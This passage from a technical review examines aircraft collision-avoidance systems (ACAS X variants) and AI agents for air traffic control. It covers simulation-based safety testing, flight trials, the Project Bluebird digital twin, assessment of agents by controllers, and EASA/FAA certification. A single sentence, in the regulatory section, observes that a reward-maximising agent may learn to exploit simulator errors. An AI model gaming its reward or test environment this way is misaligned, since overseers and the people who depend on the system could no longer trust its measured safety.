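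The encounter model is usually separate from the simpler model of motion used to compute the table. Engineers compute a table, run it through simulated encounters, count the near mid-air collisions and alerts, adjust the reward and compute the table again. After many rounds, the table can become closely fitted to the encounter model, even though value iteration never used that model.

Stroeve reports that the developers of ACAS Xu, the version for drones, used models of crewed aircraft because there were too few radar observations of drone encounters to fit a model.

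### The risk ratio and weighted tests

Studies of collision avoidance usually summarise safety with the risk ratio, the measure used for the New York air taxis. It is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it, in the same encounters. For example, if 100 of 10,000 encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the system and 10 do with it, the risk ratio is 10/100, or 0.1. Those 10 might include eight that the system failed to prevent and two that its advice caused in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. The ratio counts both kinds equally, but the two caused by the system matter more to pilots, because ignoring its advice would have been safer.

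Even an encounter model produces mostly harmless encounters, so engineers simulate the dangerous ones more often and then weight the results by the ratio of operational to test probability, as in replay. In an example with invented figures, the intruder turns late in one encounter in 1,000 and flies straight in the rest. The engineers simulate 5,000 encounters of each kind, with and without the system.

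| Encounter | Share in operation | Share in tests | Weight | Failures without system | Failures with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 100 | 5 |
| Late turn | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Without weights, the risk ratio would be 1,005/2,100, or 0.48. With them it is:

(1.998 × 5 + 0.002 × 1,000) / (1.998 × 100 + 0.002 × 2,000) = 11.99 / 203.8 ≈ 0.059

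The test also shows that late turns cause about 17% of the remaining risk, although they make up only 0.1% of encounters. A set of 10,000 unweighted encounters would have included about ten late turns and two failures among them, too few to study.

The weighted result is less precise than one might expect from 10,000 simulations. Five failures in straight encounters make up most of the numerator, and chance could easily have made them three or eight. The numerator's standard error is about 4.5, or 37% of its value. A better test of this system would simulate fewer late turns and more straight encounters, which account for most of the uncertainty.

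The weights are also only as accurate as the encounter model. If late turns actually occur in one encounter in 100, the same simulations give a risk ratio of about 0.13, more than twice the first estimate. Running more simulations with the wrong weights would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The same limit applies to the billions of simulated flight hours that MGHPCC reports for ACAS X.

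### A learned correction for crowded airspace

Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept a table for one intruder and trained a neural network to correct it for several. They did not use ACAS X itself, but computed a similar table for aircraft at the same altitude. The ownship can turn left or right at 5 or 10 degrees per second, maintain its heading, or fly freely towards its destination when there is no alert. The corrected value of each action is:

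Q(s, a) = (1 − w) Q_table(s, a) + w δ(s, a)

Q_table is the lowest value from the single-intruder lookups, δ is the network's correction, and w is the correction's weight. The network is trained by deep Q-learning to predict the return of each action. Its inputs are the direction and distance to the destination and observations of four intruders, either the four closest or the closest in each surrounding quadrant.

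During training, one ownship learns while the intruders follow the table with some randomness. Their arrival angles come from an encounter model built at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The reward penalises closeness, near mid-air collisions, sharp turns, alerts and flying away from the destination, and includes a bonus for reaching the destination.

Li and colleagues then simulated a 10 by 10 km area with random starting points and destinations. They defined a near mid-air collision as a distance of 150 metres or less. The first table gives the number of near mid-air collisions per 1,000 flight hours for the version that observes the four closest intruders.

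| Take-offs per km² per hour | No avoidance | Table, nearest intruder only | Table, all intruders | Table with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 57.6 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 85.5 | 29.0 | 92.3 | 17.4 |

The next table gives the average length of the flown route divided by the straight-line distance.

| Take-offs per km² per hour | Table, nearest intruder only | Table, all intruders | Table with correction |
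|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 3.09 | 1.44 |
| 60 | 1.30 | 7.69 | 1.62 |

The uncorrected table for all intruders worked well up to 20 take-offs but failed badly beyond that. It issued many alerts because one threatening intruder was enough to trigger a turn. Each turn lengthened the flight and brought the aircraft close to more traffic, which caused more turns. At 60 take-offs, aircraft using the table had about as many near mid-air collisions per flight hour as aircraft with no avoidance.

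It was much worse than that when measured per trip. If speeds are similar, a route 7.7 times as long takes about 7.7 times as long to fly, so a passenger's risk on one trip would be about eight times the risk with no avoidance, compared with about a third of that no-avoidance risk under the corrected system.

With the correction, the system alerted less often than with the uncorrected table for all intruders, and about as often as with the table that considers only the nearest intruder. It still advised strong turns when intruders came close. Li and colleagues conclude that early responses are less useful in dense airspace, where a winding path leads to new encounters. At 40 take-offs, the corrected system had less than a third as many near mid-air collisions as the nearest-intruder version, but its routes were about 15% longer.

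In a separate stress test, a fixed number of aircraft started in a ring and headed for its centre. The two corrected versions again had the lowest probability of a near mid-air collision. The nearest-intruder version did very badly with more than two aircraft.

These results do not show how much of the gain came from considering several intruders together. The network receives the destination as an input and its reward penalises detours, while the table contains no information about the destination. Adding a destination term to the table's values, without the network, might have been a simpler fix, but Li and colleagues did not test this. At 20 take-offs, the difference in safety between the corrected and uncorrected systems was too small to distinguish from chance.

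Learning the correction also brings back the shortage of training examples for rare states. Suppose the table gives a left turn −0.9 and a right turn −0.2, and the right turn is correct. If few training examples cover this situation, the network might give −0.1 and −0.9. With w at 0.5, the weighted totals are −0.5 and −0.55, so the aircraft turns left. The table can limit such errors only if designers keep w small or restrict the correction.

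### When pilots and altimeters differ from the model

Complete coverage of the grid protects against missing samples but not against a wrong model, including wrong assumptions about the pilot. Earlier logic was computed for pilots who respond to every alert in the same way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that safety can suffer when pilots deviate from this behavior, and they extend the method to uncertain responses.

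The small table above shows the effect. It is based on a 0.9 probability that an advisory works at each step, and the policy is to wait when three steps remain. If the true probability is 0.7, following the table in the 100–200 foot band has a value of −0.047, almost twice as bad as the predicted −0.025. With a table computed for 0.7, the system would issue the advisory immediately, for a value of −0.031.

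Stroeve studied such differences in four sets of 50,000 simulated encounters between airliners. Every encounter would end in a near mid-air collision if nobody acted. Pilot behaviour usually affected the result more than either sensor errors or the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa.

Responding slowly to an advisory can be more dangerous than ignoring it. In one of Stroeve's encounters, two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded normally, and 450 feet apart when one ignored the advisory. When that pilot responded slowly, ACAS Xa reversed the advisory just as the aircraft had begun to follow it, causing a near mid-air collision.

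Altitude errors can also change the advice ACAS Xa gives. Stroeve describes an encounter in which, with exact altitudes, ACAS Xa told one aircraft to stop descending and climb, and the two passed 1,376 feet apart. In some runs with small altitude errors, it told the same aircraft to descend faster, which led to a near mid-air collision. The customary test would miss this failure because it simulates the encounter with exact altitudes and adds a random error only to the final vertical distance.

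The table shows how much the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision rose when Stroeve put the altitude errors into the simulation itself.

| Type of encounter | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

Stroeve suggests that the designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to the customary test, making it less robust to errors that the test leaves out. This is plausible, but he did not check it by recomputing the tables with a different test. The percentage increases also start from different baselines. With exact sensors and standard pilot responses, ACAS Xa had considerably fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS II in the encounters with vertical changes, so a larger percentage increase does not by itself show that it is more dangerous.

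Another problem appeared in ACAS Xu's early guidance, which helps a remote pilot stay well clear of traffic before a collision is imminent. In one simulation, two drones flew at 110 knots on courses 45 degrees apart, and one followed the guidance. That drone kept turning away and then back towards its route, but never passed the other. Stroeve attributes this partly to the modelled pilot, who turned back as soon as the guidance allowed. The behaviour resembles the long detours in the dense-airspace simulations, where the table also did not account for the destination.

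### NASA's helicopter flights

NASA flew ACAS Xr in October 2023 over Long Island Sound, in encounters between two crewed Sikorsky helicopters. Rorie and Smith's *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* describes 33 scripted encounters, one of which the team had to drop. The intruder broadcast its position by ADS-B. In some encounters, the ownship carried out the advisories automatically.

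In the flight test, there were no near mid-air collisions, and the pilots followed every collision-avoidance advisory. In an earlier simulator study, pilots had rejected up to 40% of advisories, mostly because of nearby terrain. The flight test stayed above 1,500 feet, where terrain was not a problem, so its results are weak evidence of how pilots would respond to advisories in low-level flight.

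The response times are more informative, although there are very few. At 90 knots, in the mode designed for crewed helicopters, two manual responses took 2 seconds each. At 20 knots, three responses took almost 7 seconds on average, longer than the 5 seconds the designers assume. At low speed, the pilots also had to accelerate, but the spoken alert did not tell them to. Rorie and Smith suggest adding that instruction.

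In two encounters, the advisory changed from climb to level off and then back to climb. The pilots doubted the system because they thought the aircraft were still too close to stop climbing. Changes like this can arise when a slightly different estimate of the separation puts the aircraft in a cell with a different best action, as the small table shows. ACAS Xa penalizes changing advisories, but a high penalty would also delay necessary changes.

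ACAS Xr has separate logic for the area around an airport, where aircraft routinely fly closer together. En route, it aims to keep 4,000 feet horizontally or 450 feet vertically from an intruder, plus a 35-second allowance for closing traffic. Near an airport, it reduces the horizontal distance to 1,500 feet and drops the time allowance. An aircraft flying parallel to the runway 3,000 feet away could therefore cause an alert under the en-route logic but not the airport logic.

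NASA tested the airport logic over water by labelling the intruder as airport traffic. The pilots found that the advisories came late, at about 1 NM. Two helicopters flying head-on at 90 knots each close that distance in 20 seconds, and the manual responses took 6 seconds. The aircraft passed an average of 567 feet apart vertically but only about 550 feet apart horizontally. The pilots warned that a short delay or a wrong first response could have brought them much closer. Rorie and Smith note that the logic still needed testing around a real airport.

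### ACAS Xr at a real airport

In August 2025, Reliable Robotics, a company developing remotely piloted aircraft, tested a newer version of ACAS Xr for the FAA at Hollister, California. It flew a Cessna Caravan with the system in 56 encounters, mostly against a Cessna 182. A safety pilot on board kept the aircraft apart, while a remote pilot judged the system's advice without following it.

Reliable Robotics announced in April 2026 that the output of ACAS X had changed between en-route and airport airspace, as intended. But the company's final report to the FAA, completed in September 2025, states that the test device did not follow the airport logic. The software is designed to behave differently near airports, but the company's flights do not confirm that it did.

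This happened because the device's manufacturer had not implemented the switch to airport logic for Mode C transponder replies, which gave altitude and distance but no direction. The device relied mostly on these replies in flight. The ground tests did not reveal the omission because they used only simulated ADS-B and radar positions.

The remote pilot considered an alert or guidance necessary in 31 encounters. The system gave appropriate guidance in 21 of them and no alert or guidance in four. The pilot judged the timing acceptable in 17 cases, somewhat late in six and too late in eight. In one encounter, the guidance would have sent the aircraft towards terrain.

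Reliable Robotics suspects the position data more than ACAS Xr itself. Errors in distance often reached thousands of feet, and errors in altitude hundreds of feet. The same system had given timely advice in the ground tests with simulated data. The complaints also fit this explanation. The en-route logic protects a larger area, so using it near an airport should have made some alerts too early, but the pilot never reported an early one. Engineers could settle the question by replaying the encounters through the same software with accurate positions.

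The company also tried encounters with a small drone. For safety, the drone stayed far below the Caravan, and the software added 3,600 feet to the radar altitudes to simulate a conflict. The ground radar never detected the drone, even with a reflector attached to it, so ACAS Xr gave no alert.

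## Controllers' tests of AI agents and the regulators' requirements

A remote pilot at Hollister judged ACAS Xr's advice without following it. Controllers and instructors in Britain have similarly judged AI agents by watching them direct simulated traffic and grading them like trainees. The agents' task is tactical separation. Controllers already have software that predicts flight paths and flags possible conflicts, but they still choose the instructions themselves.

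### Project Bluebird's copy of London's airspace

Project Bluebird is a research partnership between NATS, which controls most of the UK's airspace, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. NATS and UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, pay for the work. The team has more than 40 experts, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, and hopes to develop agents that can help controllers and possibly advise them.

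The agents are trained and tested in a digital twin, a simulation built from the real system's data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin reproduces the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre. The twin uses records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, weather and controllers' instructions.

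A user chooses one or more sectors to simulate, and aircraft elsewhere repeat their recorded flights. When one of them enters a simulated sector, the agent takes control, and the twin calculates the aircraft's motion from then until it leaves the airspace. The agent therefore receives each aircraft at the time, place and altitude at which it really arrived. But replayed aircraft cannot react to what the agent does. If the agent sends an aircraft into the next sector 10 NM from where the real one entered, the traffic there will still follow its recorded paths unless a person or another agent controls that sector too.

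The twin also varies how aircraft fly. The standard performance model, BADA, predicts a single climb or descent profile for each aircraft type. Bluebird's model adds variation learned from recorded flights. In a descent, for example, it calculates the drag at each altitude h as:

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ is the average curve for the aircraft type, and each φ is a typical way that individual flights differ from it. The program draws the weights α at random for each flight. A similar formula gives the airspeed, and BADA's physical equations are used to calculate the rate of descent from drag and airspeed. Two aircraft of the same type can therefore respond differently to the same instruction, as real ones do.

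Pepper and colleagues compared this model's average prediction with recorded Boeing 737-800 descents from one week in July 2019. Its average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, against 1,009 for BADA. The comparison may favour the new model, because *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) gives July to September 2019 as the period of the training data. The remaining error is also large for this purpose. If it lasted two minutes, the aircraft would be more than 1,000 feet, the vertical separation minimum, from its predicted altitude.

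The twin reproduces ordinary variation better than emergencies. Keane and colleagues want to keep emergency, military and police flights out of its data, and a designer has to set up radio failures and airspace incursions by hand. The team can also use a language model to write a scenario, such as two aircraft in trail with a third crossing their tracks. Such scenarios can fill gaps in the records, but someone has to think of the danger first, and the scenarios don't show how often it occurs.

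Karp and Iannotta describe an early trial with recorded traffic in which an agent directed aircraft between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the layer above. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance. Their comments also helped the developers correct flaws in the digital twin, such as aircraft that entered from unrealistic places. The Turing Institute called the results promising.

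The partners planned a "shadow" trial for 2026, in which an agent would receive live data and instruct digital copies of the aircraft while controllers directed the real ones. This would test the agent on current traffic and real data feeds without putting the real aircraft at risk. But once the agent gives an instruction that differs from the controller's, the copy's path no longer matches the real aircraft's, and the outcome of the agent's decision depends on the digital twin's predictions. NATS (2026) announced that it had also used a platform based on the twin in autumn 2025, in assessments for selecting trainee controllers.

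### Small turns in training, whole instructions in use

Many RL agents would turn an aircraft 70 degrees through a series of small adjustments, while a controller would give a single instruction. The extra instructions do no harm in a simulator, but in real traffic each one takes up radio time and the pilot has to read it back. Letting the agent choose from every instruction a controller could give makes learning harder, since there are well over 100 for each aircraft.

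Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained agents on small changes and combined them afterwards. Their main tests had two Boeing 757s at the same altitude in an artificial sector, with no recorded traffic. Every six seconds, a PPO policy could turn one aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing, which makes five possible actions. It observed ten numbers, including each aircraft's direction to its next two route points and the distance between the aircraft. The reward at each step was a weighted sum of three terms:

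route = exp(−(c/6)²) − 1

instructions = n/10 − 1 if n < 10, otherwise 0

safety = (d/150 − 1) × exp(−(m/5)²) if d < 150, otherwise 0

Here c is an aircraft's distance from the centre of its route, n is the number of steps since the last instruction, d is the current distance between the two aircraft, and m is their predicted closest distance, with all distances in nautical miles. For two aircraft 30 NM apart, the safety term is −0.8 if they are heading for a collision, −0.29 if they are due to pass 5 NM apart, and about −0.015 if they are due to pass 10 NM apart. The agent therefore receives a penalty for a conflict long before separation is lost, which gives it far more to learn from than the Delft reward, which counted only actual losses.

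The instruction term encourages the agent to give its turns in bursts. The penalty for seven turns in consecutive steps is 11.5 points before weighting, if n is zero at the step of each instruction. For seven turns a minute apart, the penalty is 38.5 points.

After training, a separate program combines each burst of turns into a single instruction, such as "turn right 70 degrees". It stops the simulated clock, queries the policy for an action, updates the aircraft's assigned heading and queries the policy again. The program adds each turn to a total as long as the policy keeps outputting turns in the same direction for the same aircraft, then issues the total.

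The trained actions and the issued ones thus differ in timing. In training, seven 10-degree turns take 36 seconds from the first to the last, during which an aircraft at 450 knots flies 4.5 NM. The policy can observe how the other aircraft moves before it adds the last 10 degrees. With stacking, it commits to all 70 degrees at once. If the policy chooses the same turns either way, the path should hardly change, because the aircraft needs more than the six seconds between actions to turn 10 degrees, so its assigned heading stays ahead of its actual heading in both cases. However, stacking prevents the policy from stopping the turn early when the other aircraft does something unexpected, though it can still correct the turn later with another instruction.

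The table gives the average number of instructions in 100 test runs in which the aircraft only had to follow their routes.

| Policy | Possible actions | Instructions per run |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for instructions | 5 | 113.0 |
| Penalty | 5 | 14.5 |
| Penalty and stacking | 5 | 7.2 |
| Turns of up to 90 degrees learned directly | 37 | 6.3 |

The penalty produced most of the reduction, and stacking then halved what was left. Carvell and colleagues consider the last two policies comparable, but the difference of 0.9 between them is about twice its standard error, so the larger set of actions may have had a slight advantage here.

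The smaller set of actions did better when the aircraft also had to avoid each other. After more than 30 million training steps each, the stacked policy, which used the smaller set, lost separation once in 100 runs, and the policy with 37 actions lost it nine times. Carvell and colleagues conclude that a small set of actions makes better use of limited training. That seems right for these two policies, but they trained only one of each kind, and one loss in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7%. They give no loss count for the small set without stacking, so the effect of stacking on safety is unknown.

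Avoidance also reversed most of the earlier reduction in instructions. The stacked policy now issued an average of 81 per run, or one every 22 seconds for two aircraft. A controller with a dozen aircraft could not work at that rate. The reward may have contributed. At the end of each run, the agent could earn a bonus of up to 35 points for leaving the sector correctly, staying inside its boundaries and giving fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft. None of these conditions concerns separation, and at 81 instructions per run the policy usually missed the instruction limit.

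Stacking also worked for altitude, where it combined 15 steps of 1,000 feet into one instruction to climb 15,000 feet. These tests had only one aircraft, whereas in a busy sector a controller would often have to stop such a climb partway for other traffic.

### An examination written for trainee controllers

New controllers at NATS start with a five-month course that includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The course has to meet requirements from the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted it for machines after 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. They kept four of the six areas in which trainees receive grades:

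- Safety: keeping aircraft 5 NM or 1,000 feet apart, by methods that do not depend on a later instruction.
- Controlling: giving accurate and timely turns, climbs and descents.
- Planning: anticipating how the traffic will develop.
- Coordination: handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed.

They left out communication and human factors, since the agents send their instructions through software.

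Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the test. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote using expert interviews and training materials. Falcon uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the planned routes and altitudes and keeps the better versions. Neither uses RL, so their grades don't show how a learned policy would perform, but any agent that can connect to the twin can take the same test.

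Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises from a set that the developers keep hidden during training. An instructor observed each run, graded every area on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A separate certified assessor then read the reports and gave the final grades. The test has no fixed pass mark, but a candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass. A candidate will seldom fail for a small isolated error, but may fail for a repeated one.

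| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Hawk improved after its developers changed the rules in response to the reports. For instance, some aircraft left the sector at the wrong altitude in the first round, but all of them left at the agreed altitude in the second.

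Both agents failed on safety, even though they kept aircraft separated throughout, according to the assessor's comments. NATS teaches controllers to ensure separation, meaning that aircraft should stay apart even if the controller gives no further instruction. Suppose an aircraft at 28,000 feet needs to climb to 34,000, and another will cross its path at 31,000. A prediction may show the first aircraft well above the second by the time they meet. An agent that relies on the prediction could approve the whole climb, and usually nothing would go wrong. But if the aircraft climbs more slowly than predicted and the radio fails, the agent can't tell it to level off. It is safer to approve a climb to 30,000 feet first, and the rest once the two aircraft have passed each other.

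The assessor noted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six cases in which it failed to ensure separation. A count of losses of separation would have missed all seven. The simulation studies of learned policies mostly count such losses or near mid-air collisions, so a policy could score perfectly in one of them and fail this test. Carvell and colleagues' safety term comes closer to the NATS standard because it penalises a predicted conflict, but it assumes that both aircraft will fly as predicted.

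To check the grading, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.64, far above the level expected by chance. The instructors were about as consistent on agents as on people. With this level of agreement, a borderline candidate could still pass with one instructor and fail with another, which is one reason for having a separate assessor.

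The researchers also checked that the twin reproduced the college's exercises, by replaying trainees' instructions in it and comparing the flight paths with those from the college's own simulator. The average horizontal error was between 0.17 and 0.26 NM. In the worst exercise, the errors for about 8% of aircraft exceeded the limit of 2.5 NM or 500 feet, and the team checked by hand that these errors had not created or removed a conflict.

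### Could the examination reveal a rare failure?

Three exercises are too few to measure the rate of a rare failure directly. An agent that completes all three without losing separation could still lose it in up to 63% of exercises, at the 95% confidence level, by the formula that the 3/n bound approximates.

Examiners of human trainees judge technique rather than relying on such counts. They assume that a trainee who handles a few crossing conflicts properly, and can explain why, will handle similar ones properly too. They also know that the trainee still has advanced training to complete. The assumption is weaker for a neural network. In the analysis of Boeing's policy, a small change in the inputs switched a hard left turn to a hard right one, and an examiner who saw only the left turn would have no reason to suspect this.

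However, poor technique is much more common than loss of separation, so a short test can detect it. Six failures to ensure separation in at most a few hours of traffic show a weakness that might take thousands of hours to produce an actual loss. A short test can reveal failures that begin with a habit of leaving too little margin, but not a policy that leaves good margins almost everywhere and makes a sudden wrong turn in one unusual geometry.

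The twin could extend the examination to far more runs than instructors can watch. It simulates a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so one copy could complete a half-hour exercise in 36 seconds and 2,400 of them in a day. One of its safety measures assumes wide uncertainty in how aircraft will fly and checks whether they would stay separated without further instructions. A computer could apply this measure to the runs, and instructors could then review those with the smallest margins. This search would still need unusual traffic to start from, and the hand-made scenarios include only the dangers their designers thought of.

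Repeated testing can also lead to improvements that are specific to the test exercises. Hawk's developers used the first assessor's comments to improve the agent, and if they then tested it on the same three exercises, some of the improvement may not carry over to others. Keane and colleagues count 12 versions of the Medway assessment and propose that an agent should pass all of them, along with tests in each real sector over varied dates and times. This would reduce the problem considerably.

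The published grades do not yet include a learned agent. Bluebird has developed five mature agents, at least one of them by RL, but the two rounds in 2025 covered only Hawk and Falcon. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study built around Bluebird, describes a hypothetical learned agent that has passed the assessment and enters a supervised trial on live traffic. The case study explores what evidence such a trial would need, but leaves open whether the assessment would have to change for RL.

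### Advice learned from controllers' records

Another way to make an agent behave like a controller is to train it on what controllers have done. JARVIS, a project under the European research partnership SESAR, tested advice of this kind in March 2025 at ENAC, the French civil aviation university. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes the trial. Over three days, eight licensed en-route controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, separated simulated traffic under three conditions:

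1. A tool that only detected conflicts.
2. The same tool with AI advice trained on real controllers' decisions.
3. The same tool with advice from a method based on expert judgement.

The design has an advantage over Bluebird's assessment because it tests the advice with the people who would use it. The third condition also helps separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of having any advice at all. SESAR said after the trial that it was too early to give even provisional outcomes. A trial with eight controllers could show whether the advice is acceptable and roughly how it affects their work, but three days of traffic would offer few chances to see how they respond to rare, dangerously wrong advice.

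Training on controllers' recorded decisions teaches an agent things that are hard to write into a reward, such as when to act, how large a turn to give and which of two aircraft to move. Pilots and controllers would find its instructions familiar. The weakness is that controllers usually resolve a conflict minutes ahead, so nearly every recorded decision was made while the situation was still comfortable. If one flight in 100,000 came close to losing separation, Bluebird's 20 million flights would include 200 examples, or about six for each of the 32 sectors.

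Records also show only the instruction the controller chose. If a controller turned an aircraft left with 20 NM to spare, the record can't show whether a right turn would have worked or how long the controller could have waited. An RL agent can try both turns in a simulator.

An agent that copies controllers can also drift into situations unlike those in its training records. If 1% of its decisions differ from what a controller would have chosen, about 39% of sessions with 50 decisions will contain at least one such decision. Most will be harmless, but a bad one leads to traffic that a controller would not have allowed to develop, and the records have few examples of how to recover from it.

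According to Keane and colleagues, Bluebird's RL agent uses both PPO and behavioural cloning, which trains a network to reproduce recorded decisions. Cloning can teach the agent ordinary technique, and practice in simulation can then expose it to dangerous encounters that the records lack. The simulated practice may also weaken that technique unless the reward continues to favour it.

### What EASA and the FAA ask of a learned function

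The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA have issued guidance on machine learning and are still developing it. Keane and colleagues used EASA's 2024 concept paper to plan the evidence for Bluebird's twin, and their plan shows what an applicant would have to provide. The concept paper distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that works in a team with them (Level 2) and AI that acts with little or no supervision (Level 3). It gives guidance for the first two levels. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3 because the agents can choose and carry out actions while a person keeps some power to override them. A tool that only recommends instructions would fit the guidance more easily.

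An applicant first has to define the operating conditions, which EASA calls the operational domain. For the twin, this means civil traffic in en-route airspace. The system should then detect when it has left these conditions and warn its users that its output is no longer reliable. Keane and colleagues suggest that an agent could give up control at that point. This protects against unfamiliar traffic only if a controller has enough time and attention to take over. Narrow conditions make the evidence easier to collect, but an aircraft with an emergency may still cross the sector even if the definition excludes it.

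The training data must be complete and representative of the operating conditions. One method in EASA's guidance is to divide the range of possible situations into cells and check that the data fill them adequately. This soon becomes impractical for RL. In the action-stacking experiment, the policy for two aircraft takes ten numbers as input. Dividing each into ten bands gives 10 billion cells, and the 32 million training steps could have reached at most 0.3% of them. Many cells describe impossible or harmless situations, so an applicant would need a convincing way to choose the ones that matter.

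Data requirements of this kind are easiest to apply to a fixed set of examples, which engineers can inspect before training begins. An RL agent, however, produces its own examples as it learns, so the applicant would have to show that the simulator is realistic and that the agent encountered enough critical states in it. Keane and colleagues have a plan for showing that the simulator is realistic, but do not yet claim to have done so. They also question whether engineers can assess an agent separately from the twin it trained in. Their doubt is reasonable, because an agent that maximises its reward may learn to exploit an error in the simulator, such as aircraft that always climb a little too fast.

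A person overseeing an AI agent needs to understand its decisions as well as have the authority to intervene. EASA's guidance calls for explanations suited to the user's expertise and the time available, and for records that let investigators identify unusual behaviour. Bluebird's display highlights the aircraft that influenced a decision and draws the agent's planned path. According to the decades of human-factors research cited in the hypothetical case study, people who only monitor automation lose track of the situation, and reading explanations takes attention away from watching the traffic.

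In-service monitoring has to cover the incoming data as well as the agent. In the case study's example, a radar gap or an outdated flight plan could make a recommendation wrong without any obvious sign. The case study also discusses using the critic's value estimate as a live measure of confidence, with the caution that a low value means only lower expected reward. The estimate may be least reliable in states that the agent rarely visited in training, which is when controllers need it most. An independent run-time monitor would not depend on that estimate.

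Keane and colleagues report that EASA's guidance and the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance both treat learning during operation as incompatible with current certification. Developers can comply with this restriction by freezing an RL policy before use.

EASA's definition of AI is broad enough to include RL. As Stroeve quotes it, the definition covers technology that generates outputs such as recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. He argues that it covers even the hand-written rules of a collision-avoidance system. However, the case study finds no established certification pathway for RL agents in safety-critical air traffic control, and describes the UK regulator's guidance as emerging and incomplete.

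The evidence needed on rare encounters is also unsettled. For operational use, Keane and colleagues would also search for failure modes, test at the edges of the safe operating range, and measure the worst results instead of averages. Measuring the worst results matters a great deal for separation because an average can hide losses. If the closest distance is 12 NM in 990 of 1,000 runs and 3 NM in the other ten, the average is 11.9 NM, but the worst 1% are all losses of separation. An applicant would still have to agree with the regulator on how many encounters to test and what failure rate to accept.

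Stroeve also argues that the tests for approval should be sufficiently independent of the models that designers used to tune the system. If an agent was trained in Bluebird's twin, the applicant would need to test it with separately developed models of aircraft, sensors and pilots, because good results in the same twin would not be enough.
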